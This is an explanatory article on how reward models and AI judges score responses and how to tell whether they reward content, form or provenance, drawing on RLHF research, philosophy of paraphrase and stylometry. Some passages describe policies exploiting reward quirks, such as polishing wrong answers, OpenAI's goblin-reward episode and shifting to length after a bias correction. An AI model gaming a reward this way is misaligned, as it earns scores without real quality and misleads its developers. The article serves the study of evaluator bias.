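# How to tell whether a reward model rewards content, form or provenance

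## What reward models and AI judges do, and why their scores are hard to read

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to represent the response's quality. An AI judge is an ordinary language model instructed to score a response or choose the better of two. Developers use both kinds of evaluator to train language models, to pick the best of several answers and to rank models against each other. Human evaluators, or raters, did this work first and still supply some of the data, but each of their judgements costs far more.

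A response can earn a high score because it is correct and does what the user asked (content), because it has a tidy layout or a confident tone (form), or because it bears the marks of a particular model whose writing the evaluator tends to score highly (provenance). The three tend to go together in ordinary data, since a model that is right more often may also write in a more polished and more recognisable way. The score is a single number without reasons, so it doesn't show how much each of the three contributed.

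### From comparisons to a score

Reward models exist because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from OpenAI's ChatGPT. There is no answer key to show which poem is better, but a reader can still prefer one, and judging between two answers is much easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train models.

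A rater sees a prompt and two or more responses, preferably from the model being trained or a closely related one, and marks a preference. A common scale has five points, with a tie in the middle, while some projects use eight points, which rules out ties. Most training then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. "Chosen" means only that the response was judged better than the alternative, so both may be right or both wrong. ChatGPT's interface once offered Lambert two answers that were very close in content. In such a case, a rater has to choose based on something other than content, or at random. Some pairs don't need a rater. In mathematics, a program can check the solutions and pair a correct one with an incorrect one.

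To turn the pairs into a scoring function, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

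The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. It does this by reducing a loss, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), computed for each pair. The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points, 0.69 when the two tie, and 3.05 when the chosen response trails by three. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

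A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict the raters' choices, whether or not the raters chose because of that feature. Neither the formula nor the loss refers to truth, layout or authorship.

The formula also makes simplifying assumptions about raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, and that it makes no difference which annotator gave the label. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The single-number assumption matters most for reading a score. In Zhao's example, a rater comparing two answers to a medical question prefers a cautious one to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution, or how much they would have valued brevity in another pair. The reward model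 has to infer one scale from many such labels, and several scales may fit them equally well.

Only differences between answers to the same prompt carry meaning. Add any constant c(x) to every score for prompt x, and the constant cancels:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the comparisons cannot fix the zero point. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, gives average scores for HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations with human preference labels. The chosen responses average −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. The gap of about four points is meaningful even though the minus signs are not.

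This limits how a developer can use the scores. Lambert gives a small example with five prompts and four scored responses to each, where the developer wants to choose five responses to train on. The developer could take the best response to each prompt, which relies only on score differences within a prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall would instead select two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, and would rely on comparisons between responses to different prompts, which the training data never contained.

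In practice the levels are less arbitrary than the algebra allows. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five open models and tried to predict the average score from the prompt alone. For one reward model, a simple linear predictor explained between 46 and 59 per cent of the variance on new prompts, depending on which model had written the responses. They speculate that reward models may settle on a common scale because it helps them to generalise across prompts. But an arbitrary offset that changed smoothly with the topic would also be predictable, so predictability does not show that the level measures quality. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would fix the levels relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*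 (2024) finds no theoretical reason not to collect such comparisons, and argues that they can improve label quality.

### How an AI judge differs

A trained reward model's criteria are stored in its weights, whereas the developer of an AI judge writes them into a prompt and can change them by editing it. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. Under this prompt, the judge has to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation, and finally choose A, B or a tie. The judge is also told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Newer judge prompts often contain a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one question. One rubric, for a museum curator's request, requires exactly five artefacts, which is a matter of content, and a well-organised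 response, which is largely a matter of form.

A judge's explanation makes it look easier to interpret than a reward model, but the prompt only records what its author wanted. Telling a judge to ignore length does not ensure that it will, and its verdicts also reflect preferences it learned in training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of a bias that every verdict shares. Developers also use judges to label the pairs on which they train reward models, so this bias can spread to those models.

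### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Rufus-Air*, a recent example, took only the prompts from HH-RLHF for its RLHF stage. The policy wrote its own responses, and an openly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored them. The score also included a penalty proportional to length, since the aim was concise answers.

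In best-of-N selection, the system writes N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In rejection sampling, developers then train the policy on the highest-scoring answers, commonly chosen from 10 to 30 or more per prompt. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also lists data filtering as a use. Its tests indicate that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the training setup.

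Leaderboards use comparisons to rank whole models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes 220 knowledge-work tasks on which a judge panel compares outputs in pairs. The wins and losses become Elo ratings, which rest on much the same logistic rule as Bradley–Terry. In an earlier version of the test, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GDPval, a related benchmark, uses human experts. As Epoch AI describes it, the expert sees the task and two unlabelled documents, one by a model and one by a human professional, and ranks them. Hiding the labels removes one way provenance could affect the ranking, but a document's style may still reveal whether a model or a person wrote it.

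A quirk in a score can have large effects through these uses. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI traced a surge in mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers to a single reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, to fix the problem, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words.

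### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks what a jacket cost before a 20 per cent discount brought it down to £80. The right answer is £100, but a common mistake is to add 20 per cent to £80, which gives £96. Suppose also that a well-known model, Model M, usually opens its answers with "Let's unpack this."

An ordinary preference pair might compare a correct, neatly laid-out answer by Model M with a wrong, untidy one by a weaker model. Suppose three evaluators score both answers. The content evaluator gives one point for a correct answer, the form evaluator gives one for polished presentation, and the provenance evaluator gives one for Model M's opening words. All three score the first answer 1 and the second 0, and any sensible rater would also prefer the first. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the evaluators.

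We can separate these properties by varying them independently, so that correct answers are no more likely than incorrect ones to be polished or to sound like Model M.

| Answer | Text | Content evaluator | Form evaluator | Provenance evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, polished, Model M's manner | Let's unpack this. The sale price is 80% of the original. **Original price: £80 ÷ 0.8 = £100.** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
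| B: correct, plain | sale price is 80% of the original so 80 / 0.8, 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: wrong, polished | The original is 20% more than the sale price. **Original price: £80 × 1.2 = £96.** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: wrong, plain, Model M's manner | Let's unpack this. original is 20% more than the sale price so 80 x 1.2, 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The content evaluator picks B over both C and D, but the form evaluator picks C over B, and the provenance evaluator picks D over B. The evaluators' averages also differ. In the ordinary pair, the form evaluator appeared to award a full point for correctness, but across the four answers it gives correct and wrong ones the same average score, 0.5.

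In these four answers, Model M's opening appears only when the answer is either both correct and polished or neither. An evaluator that rewarded polish in correct answers and penalized it in wrong ones could therefore produce the same scores as the provenance evaluator. Ruling that out requires testing all eight combinations of correctness, polish and Model M's opening.

In the ordinary pair, polish was a confounder for correctness, meaning that it varied along with correctness and also affected the score, so the two effects mixed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a reward model favours positive sentiment. If the negative texts in the data also have more typos and sloppier formatting, comparing the two groups' average scores can show a large apparent effect of sentiment even when the reward model does not respond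 to sentiment at all. More data of the same kind will not help. The researcher needs the treatment effect, which is the average change in score when one property changes and all else stays fixed. To find the effect of the opening words of answer D, we can delete "Let's unpack this" and score the answer again. The provenance evaluator's score falls from 1 to 0, and the other two evaluators' scores stay the same.

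Content, form and provenance are also correlated in real preference data. In the HH-RLHF figures from *Rufus-Air*, the chosen responses are on average about 8 per cent longer than the rejected ones, so a reward model could gain a little accuracy from length alone. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM, a set of human preferences over responses from 21 language models. The strongest determinant of how well the reward models predicted the raters' choices was which model had written the response. The reward models broadly favoured the same language models that people favoured, so the pattern could reflect better answers, a familiar manner or both. OpenAI's goblin audit compared answers to the same problem but held nothing else fixed. An answer with a goblin in it may also be nerdier throughout, and the reward was designed to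 favour nerdiness.

Holding all else fixed is harder with real answers than with a sum about a jacket. Lambert prints two explanations of RLHF from the same family of models, one from before preference training and one from after. He says the information is similar but the second answer is longer, with more structure and formatting. But only the second mentions recommendation systems, so a rater who preferred it might have been rewarding the extra content, the numbered lists or the length.

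## Content, form and provenance defined

Content is what a response asserts, answers or does, including whether it is correct. Form is how the response presents that content, including its layout, wording, tone and how many words it uses to convey the same information. A numbered list is a matter of form because a paragraph could make the same claims. Provenance is who or what produced the text.

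### Ways of saying the same thing

Form depends on there being more than one way to say the same thing. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, Wang's survey of methods for working out who wrote a text, illustrates this with examples from the literary scholar David Hoover. One writer might say "We could not find the right care-giver for her", while another, describing nearly the same situation, might write "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". The two sentences differ in both words and grammar.

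Wang defines writing style as the observable formal choices in a text, meaning its words, constructions and punctuation and their proportions. Authorial style is narrower and covers the choices a writer makes repeatedly across texts. One use of the word "predicament" is part of the form of one sentence. If the writer keeps choosing such words, they become part of an authorial style and a clue to who wrote a later text.

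Researchers also use "style" in a third way, in work on style transfer, which rewrites a text to change one attribute. Wang notes that the word there covers formality, politeness and even sentiment. Changing the sentiment usually changes the content, however, because a favourable review of a restaurant makes different claims from an unfavourable one.

Content is also narrower than topic. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) treats two utterances as having the same content only if they are paraphrases of each other. Two people discussing their hobbies share a topic but may have nothing else in common. The £100 and £96 answers to the jacket question share a topic and most of their vocabulary, yet they contradict each other. If a comparison matches texts on topic alone, a difference in score could still come from content.

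### Where provenance fits

Provenance is a fact about a text's history that its words alone do not determine. Jorge Luis Borges imagined an author, Pierre Menard, who tries to write a novel that matches *Don Quixote* word for word. Menard's text and Cervantes's would have the same form and, on a plain reading, the same content, but different origins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman held that Menard had merely produced another copy of Cervantes's text. But he held that even a perfect copy of a Rembrandt painting is not a Rembrandt.

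A reward model that receives only a prompt and a response must give identical texts the same score, whoever wrote them. Provenance can affect the score only through something in the input, such as a label ("written by Model M") or a clue in the text. The clue can be in the form, like Model M's habit of opening with "Let's unpack this", or in the content. Wang cites a system that identified authorship from content words alone and scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark was labelled "cross-topic", so differences in subject should have made content words a poor guide.

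According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman used "style" for the features characteristic of an author, period, place or school, which work like a signature. An author's habit of writing about social issues rather than battles is therefore part of that author's style, even though it is a matter of content.

Labels are easier to study than signs in the text because a researcher can swap a label without changing the response, whereas removing a sign also changes the form or the content, if only slightly. A label can still have indirect effects. Goodman observed that people who learn that one of two indistinguishable pictures is a copy start looking for differences between them. Similarly, a rater who believes that an answer came from a weak model may search it harder for mistakes and find more.

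### The argument that form should not count

The simplest argument against rewarding form has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two texts can have the same content and different forms.
2. An evaluator should reward content alone.
3. Therefore, two such texts should get the same score.

Under premise 2, the score depends on response A only through its content, c(A), so r(x, A) = f(x, c(A)) for some function f. Therefore, if c(A) = c(B), then r(x, A) = r(x, B). The argument is valid, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to dispute a premise.

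If premise 1 is false, and no two texts ever share their content, the conclusion is vacuously true because it applies to no pair of texts. An evaluator could then favour any layout, and its designers could always say that it was responding to a small difference in content.

Hoover's sentences already cast some doubt on premise 1, because they differ in content for a relative deciding whether to step in. "We could not find the right care-giver" describes a failed search, while "had us in a predicament" leaves open whether the search eventually succeeded.

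In *The Status of Style*, Goodman finds the formula that subject is the "what" of a text and style the "how" to be "full of faults". He argues that some notable features of style belong to what a text says rather than how it says it. He also rejects the common view that style depends on an artist's conscious choice among alternatives. Premise 1 can accommodate both points. An author's preference for social issues over battles counts as content. And since an evaluator compares finished texts, an alternative wording only has to exist, whether or not the writer considered it.

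Goodman's work on synonymy is a more direct threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains his argument, which starts from the idea that two terms have the same meaning if they apply to the same things. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, so by this test they would be synonyms. Goodman therefore also compared the longer phrases that contain each term. "Unicorn picture" and "centaur picture" apply to different pictures, so the stricter test correctly separates "unicorn" from "centaur". But it also separates every other pair. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description, so even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ in meaning. Since anyone can build such a phrase for any two terms, Goodman accepted that no two different expressions are strictly synonymous and treated likeness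 of meaning as a matter of degree. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" are very alike because only contrived phrases separate them.

Premise 1 must then be that two texts can be sufficiently alike in content, meaning that any remaining difference in content doesn't matter for the task. Overall similarity is a poor measure of this. Deleting "not" from "do not exceed two tablets" removes one word and reverses the advice, while cutting whole paragraphs from a repetitive answer can leave every claim in place.

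The critic Cleanth Brooks raised a different objection, from poetry. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, he describes a true poem as "an experience rather than any mere statement about experience". He thinks its unity lies in a balance of connotations and attitudes, which a prose summary loses. But Lamarque (2015), in *Semantic Finegrainedness and Poetic Value*, quotes him allowing paraphrases as pointers and shorthand, so long as nobody mistakes them for the essence of the poem. Kivy (2011), in contrast, argues in *Paraphrasing Poetry (for Profit and Pleasure)* that if a poem has a meaning at all, someone can express it in other words.

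In *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, Currie and Frascaroli (2021) accept that no single paraphrase can express everything a poem means, but they doubt that a poem has some meaning that no paraphrase can express. Their example is a line by T. S. Eliot in which three white leopards sit under a juniper tree. Readers assume that there are exactly three leopards and that they are in the tree's shade, not buried beneath it. A paraphrase can state either fact, but stating the number outright adds an unwanted suggestion, because "exactly three leopards" makes a reader wonder why there might have been four.

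This is a practical problem for anyone who rewrites a response to change its form, since a small clarification can alter the content. The problem also arises outside poetry. Currie and Frascaroli discuss a theory on which context adjusts the sense of almost every word. For example, a diner who calls a steak "raw" means, roughly, that it is too undercooked to eat. If no paraphrase captures that sense exactly, then paraphrase is incomplete everywhere. Even so, the waiter should do the same thing whether the diner says "raw" or "too undercooked to eat", and premise 1 only requires content to be the same in that sense.

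### Form and the task

Premise 2 is harder to defend. A cook can follow numbered steps more easily than a long paragraph, and someone helping a person who is choking needs the instruction first and the explanation second. In each case, two answers could make the same claims but one would be more useful, so a designer who wants helpful answers has no reason to score them equally.

A defender of the argument can reply that whether form is irrelevant depends on the stated task. Layout should not count if a shop's software will only extract the jacket's original price from the answer, but the order of the steps should count if a shopper wants to learn how to work out such prices. The premise that form is irrelevant must then be judged for each task, since it is true of some and false of others.

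Lamarque makes a similar argument about poetry. He argues that readers demand the unity of form and content in a poem, rather than discover it, because they have chosen to read the poem for its own sake. A reader who only wants to know what the poem is about can make do with a summary. In most other settings, people want to get an idea across, and it matters less which words they use.

The reply is only useful if designers state the task before they look at the scores. Otherwise they could excuse any bias by declaring the favoured form part of the task. Even a stated task can be unclear. Under the MT-Bench prompt, the judge must consider the level of detail but ignore length, even though more detailed answers are usually longer.

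### When a feature is spurious

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a formal version of the idea that a feature should not count. They distinguish the evaluator's score, r, from the true reward, R, which is how good the response really is. They also take a list of measurable features, φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, politeness and hedging, and an audit distribution, which is the fixed set of prompts and responses used for testing. A feature φᵢ is spurious if, given the prompt and the other features, the expected true reward does not depend on it:

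E[R | x, φ₁, …, φ_K] = E[R | x, every φⱼ except φᵢ]

Here E[R | …] is the average true reward among responses that match on everything after the bar. The feature φᵢ is spurious if, among responses to one prompt that agree on all the other features, this average is the same for every value of φᵢ. Otherwise Lamparth and colleagues call it structurally relevant.

Suppose there are 200 answers to the jacket question. Of the 100 polished answers, 80 are correct, and of the 100 plain ones, 40 are correct. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If polish is the only feature on the list, it is structurally relevant, because polished answers average 0.8 and plain ones average 0.4. If correctness is added to the list, polish becomes spurious although the answers are the same, because polished and plain answers both average 1 when correct and 0 when wrong. Lamparth and colleagues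 have surface attributes in mind when they speak of features, but a test of layout can go wrong unless the list also includes a measure of content.

Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on the choice of prompts, because the definition requires that the feature make no difference for practically every prompt in the audit distribution. Rhyme affects the quality of a sonnet but not of an arithmetic answer. In a test set that mixed the two, rhyme would therefore count as structurally relevant, even though an evaluator would be wrong to reward it in arithmetic. Designers can avoid this by applying the definition to one kind of task at a time.

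The definition does not include the evaluator's own score, r, so polish may be spurious whether or not a given reward model responds to it. A reward model has a form bias only if polish raises r while leaving R unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues also interpret spuriousness causally, calling a feature spurious if it affects the true reward only through other features on the list. They warn that spurious features cannot be fully identified from preference data alone, and they prove that scores on the audit distribution cannot guarantee that a bias correction has worked.

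### Form as quality and form as evidence

In the example of the 200 answers, polish is evidence of quality but not part of it. A polished answer is twice as likely to be correct as a plain one, but polishing a wrong answer leaves it wrong. The cook's numbered steps are part of quality, because numbering the steps of the same recipe makes it easier to follow. We can tell the two cases apart by changing the form, keeping the content the same and checking whether the reader is better off.

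When form contributes to the quality of a response, a reward model can fairly reward it in proportion to how much it helps. For example, a recipe deserves some credit for numbered steps, but one that confuses salt with sugar should still score below a correct recipe written as a single paragraph.

When form is only evidence that an answer is correct, it is a fair reason to prefer the answer in fewer situations. Suppose someone has to pick one of the 200 answers and cannot check the arithmetic. A random answer is correct 60 per cent of the time and a random polished answer 80 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to choose a polished one. Once someone has checked the arithmetic, a correct answer is worth the same whether it is plain or polished.

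The evidence also stops being useful when writers can earn points by imitating it. If a policy learns to polish every answer without getting better at arithmetic, 60 per cent of its answers will still be correct, but all of them will be polished, so choosing a polished answer will be no better than choosing at random. Evidence of quality can be good enough for a single choice among existing answers but bad to reward in training.

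Provenance nearly always matters only as evidence of an answer's quality. If Model M is usually right about tax, its name on an answer is a reason to trust the answer before checking it, but not afterwards. The exceptions are tasks where the origin itself matters. For example, a witness statement is valuable because the witness made it, and the same words from someone who was not there would be worthless.

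### Hard cases

A hedge is content when it indicates how confident the reader should be, and it can then be accurate or inaccurate. "The last train leaves at 23:40" and "I think the last train leaves at 23:40, but check the timetable" are different claims. If a model marks a hundred answers as 70 per cent certain, about seventy of them should be correct. An evaluator can fairly reward that match between confidence and accuracy, whereas a flat penalty for hedging would encourage false certainty. Other hedges are only habits of phrase. "It is perhaps worth noting that Paris is the capital of France" expresses no real doubt, and cutting the first six words loses nothing. Lamparth and colleagues, who list hedging as a surface feature, point out that penalising length discourages it, so a correction aimed at form can change the content of a model's answers.

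Tables raise the opposite difficulty, since they can make an answer much more useful without adding a claim. Suppose a user is choosing between four suppliers and wants the price, delivery time and minimum order for each. A paragraph can hold all twelve figures, but a table makes them easier to compare, so it improves the answer for this user. The same table would be clutter for someone who asked only what the cheapest supplier charges, and close to useless for someone listening to the answer through a speaker. A fixed bonus for tables would be wrong in both of those cases.

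Length is harder to classify because a word count mixes content with form. Advice on ibuprofen gets longer if it adds a warning for people who have had a stomach ulcer, which is a difference in content. It also gets longer if it repeats the dose at the end, which in a short answer is only a difference in form. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard case of a partly informative feature. It contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness, but it is also associated with hedging, padding and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Their definition therefore generally makes length structurally relevant, and they accept that their framework will overlook some cases where correcting another bias leads the policy to exploit length instead. A finer list of features would measure comprehensiveness separately, and much of the remaining length would be padding.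 Even then, extra content does not always improve an answer, as when advice on treating a headache includes the history of ibuprofen.

Tone can affect a reply's quality even when the facts are the same. Suppose a user writes that her father has died and asks how to cancel his phone contract. Two replies list the same correct steps, but one opens with "Great question!" and the other with "I'm sorry about your father." The condolence is content, because offering it is something the reply does. Whether the rest of the reply is calm or breezy is form, and it affects quality here because a breezy reply could hurt her. An evaluator can fairly prefer the gentler reply, but it should not add points for each further sentence of sympathy, which delays the instructions she asked for.

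The argument that form should not count has almost no force for poems. Lamarque discusses an example by the philosopher Ernie Lepore, from Coleridge's *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, where snowy cliffs send out "a dismal sheen" that rhymes with "between" two lines later. If "lustre" replaces "sheen", the statement about the cliffs is much the same, but the rhyme is lost. Someone who asked for a ballad would have good reason to mark the new version down. Currie and Frascaroli compare the poet to an archer, whose shot people admire for its skill, even though anyone could walk up to the target and push the arrow in by hand. In their view, a poem is an achievement in a particular choice of words, and no paraphrase preserves that achievement. An evaluator comparing Lambert's two goldfish poems should therefore attend closely to their wording and judge how well it works, since an evaluator that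 only counted rhymes would give high marks to doggerel.

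## How authorship researchers separate style from topic

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and its oldest task is to work out who wrote a text. Writers tend to return to the same subjects, so a program can often name the right author by recognising the subject instead of the style. Topic confounds this task much as form confounds tests of an evaluator. Researchers have therefore developed content controls, which are study designs that hold content or topic fixed so that only style differs. Each has a counterpart that could help test a reward model or an AI judge.

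### How topic gives an author away

In authorship attribution, a program picks the author of a disputed text from several candidates, using samples of their writing. In authorship verification, it decides whether two texts have the same author. In both tasks, the program reduces each text to measurements, such as the frequency of "the" or of each three-character sequence (a character trigram), and compares them. According to Wang, attribution can be more than 90 per cent accurate with a few hundred such features and a few thousand words from each of 50 candidates.

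Some of that accuracy can come from topic. *Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion* (Stamatatos, 2017) lists the words that best distinguish ten Reuters journalists in a collection of business news. "Prague" appears in 74 articles, all by the same journalist. A program that linked the city with the journalist would do well on more articles from the same beat, but the link would not help it recognise the journalist's private letters. Leaving out place names does not solve the problem, because topic also affects much smaller units. Wang gives the example of a writer whose available texts are about theatre, so the writer's profile contains too many instances of "th".

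If each author keeps to the same topics, relying on topic raises the program's score even on new texts, so testing on them will not expose this shortcut. Testing on new topics removes the advantage. But *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) points out that neither test explains a program's errors. If accuracy falls on a new topic, the program may never have learned the author's style, or the change of topic may have misled it.

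### Measures that should not depend on topic

One remedy is to count only features that seem unrelated to topic. Researchers usually choose function words such as "and", "to" and "that", because writers need them on any topic. Mikros and Argiri, in *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution*, tested this assumption on 200 Greek newspaper articles by two authors. Each author had written 50 on culture and 50 on politics, so topic alone could not identify the author.

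Researchers in one study calculated 68 measures that in theory don't depend on topic, including the frequencies of ten function words, the frequency of each letter, word lengths and vocabulary richness. A classifier that could select from these measures identified the author of 96 per cent of the articles. But a classifier using the same measures identified the topic of 79.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

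Mikros and Argiri then tested whether each measure differed between the authors, whether it differed between the topics, and whether the difference between the authors changed with the topic. Four of the ten function words varied with both author and topic, and only the word for "and" varied with the author alone. Average sentence length hardly differed between the two topics overall, but one author wrote longer sentences than the other about culture and shorter ones about politics. A program that learned from the culture articles to attribute long sentences to that author would have picked the wrong author for the politics articles.

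With only the 22 measures that seemed to reflect the author and not the topic, the accuracy of topic classification fell to 49 per cent, while that of author classification fell only to 93 per cent. These measures therefore kept most of the information about the author without the information about topic. The result is weaker than it looks because Mikros and Argiri chose the measures using the same articles on which they tested them. Topic accuracy was therefore likely to fall to chance on these articles, and the same measures might still distinguish sport from science.

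### Masking the words that carry topic

Masking hides the words that are likely to reveal the topic and keeps the rest of the text. Stamatatos's procedure keeps the k most frequent words in English and, in every other word, replaces each letter with an asterisk and each digit with a hash sign. It leaves punctuation unchanged. With k set to 100, a sentence about new cars begins `The **** , ******** ******* than the **** ******`. A reader can still see the word lengths, the punctuation and the comparison with "than", but not that the sentence is about cars.

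Stamatatos tested masking on *Guardian* columnists, training on articles about one topic and testing on others. Wang reports that masking raised accuracy from 66.2 to 75.1 per cent, and from 39.4 to 58.9 per cent when the test texts were also of a different genre. On the Reuters journalists, who keep to their own subjects, masking lowered accuracy from 80.6 to 78.2 per cent. Heavy masking worked best for the *Guardian* texts, with an average k of 150. The best k for the Reuters texts was 2,000, which left far more of the subject matter visible.

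Masking can also remove style, since preferring "terrific" to "great" is a stylistic choice. In an experiment by Sundararajan and Woodard, described by Wang, hiding names raised accuracy across topics in the *Guardian* texts from 70.4 to 80.3 per cent, but hiding all the common nouns left it about the same, at 69.1 per cent. In a different collection, where the domain did not change, hiding the common nouns lowered accuracy by 14 points. Names therefore seem the safest words to remove.

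Neural networks that learn their own representation of an author's writing have mostly done worse with fixed masks. In one retrieval test that Wang cites, masking words by part of speech lowered the success rate from 22.6 to 19.1 per cent, while a mask that the network learned raised it to 24.7 per cent. Wang does not think the evidence can explain why these results differ from Stamatatos's, because the studies used different models, masks and tasks.

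### Balancing topics and swapping them

Researchers can separate style from topic without altering the texts by controlling who writes about what. In *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples*, Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin (2009) collected samples from 21 students, who each covered the same six topics in each of six genres, including essays, emails, blogs, chat and interviews. Because every student covered the same topics, a sample's topic could not reveal whose it was.

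This crossed design also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Wang reports that a program trained on five topics and tested on the sixth was 94 per cent accurate, while one trained on five genres and tested on the sixth was 82 per cent accurate. In this corpus, a change of genre reduced accuracy more than a change of topic, which a study that varied only the topic could not have found. However, the students wrote to assigned prompts, and people who choose their own subjects may write differently. Wang also warns that three of the studies most often cited on topic effects use this one corpus, so their results are not independent.

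A domain swap is a harsher test because the topic now points to the wrong author. In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020) used fan fiction, stories that fans write with the characters and settings of an existing work. They treated each existing work, such as *Harry Potter*, as a domain. Each trial used two authors who had both written about the same two works. The researchers trained the program on the first author's stories about one work and the second author's stories about the other. They then ran an ordinary test with the same pairing of authors and works, and a swapped test with the pairing reversed.

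A program that recognised only the author would score 100 per cent on both tests, while one that recognised only the fictional world would score 100 per cent on the ordinary test and zero on the swapped one. With character trigrams as features, naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, fell from 100 per cent on the ordinary test to 44.6 per cent on the swapped one. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so its answers matched the fictional world slightly more often than the author. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, fell from 98.9 to 67.4 per cent with the same features, but it lost only 7 to 8 points when Bischoff and colleagues applied Stamatatos's masking first.

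Character trigrams do contain information about the author, despite these falls. When Bischoff and colleagues trained the programs on equal amounts of each author's writing about both works, naive Bayes was 95.3 per cent accurate, and still 91.7 per cent accurate on stories about a third work that was absent from the training data. In the swap experiment, author and fictional world were perfectly correlated in the training data, so a program could fit that data equally well by learning either one.

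A few counterexamples can help. In a second version of the swap, the training data contained 600 extracts with the usual pairing for each author and 10 with the reverse. The support vector machine's loss fell from 31.5 to 15.4 points, though it also had about three times as much text to learn from. Naive Bayes hardly improved.

Bischoff and colleagues also trained a neural network to suppress the domain. One part of the network learned to recognise the author and another learned to recognise the fictional world. Training adjusted the representation they shared to make the author easier to recognise and the fictional world harder. This network lost 3.9 points under the swap. Masking combined with the support vector machine lost 3.6 to 3.9 points and was more accurate on both tests.

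### Comparing people in the same conversation

Swaps and crossed corpora need authors who write about several known topics. Wegmann and colleagues controlled for topic more easily by using conversations on Reddit, a discussion site. People replying to each other usually discuss the same thing, so two comments by different people in one conversation should differ less in topic than two comments from anywhere on the site.

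Researchers trained a model to turn each Reddit comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar comments close together. They measured its success by AUC, here the chance that the model places a random pair of comments by one author closer together than a random pair by two authors. A model trained without controlling for topic scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere on Reddit. The score fell to 0.63 when each pair came from the same subreddit, a forum on one subject, and to 0.58 when each pair came from the same conversation.

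The composition of the pairs explains much of the fall. Both texts came from the same subreddit in about 55 per cent of the same-author pairs, compared with 2 per cent of the random different-author pairs. A shared subject was strong evidence of a shared author, so the model could match authors by subject without learning anything about style.

Wegmann and colleagues also used conversations to train better models. Each training example had three comments: an anchor A₁, another comment A₂ by the same author, and a comment B by someone else in the same conversation as the anchor. Training reduced this loss:

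max(0, d(A₁, A₂) − d(A₁, B) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, set to 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose A₂ is 0.4 from the anchor and B is 0.7 from it. B is correctly further away, but the loss is still 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2. The loss reaches zero only when B is at least 0.5 further from the anchor than A₂ is. Since B comes from the same conversation as the anchor, the model cannot separate them by topic alone.

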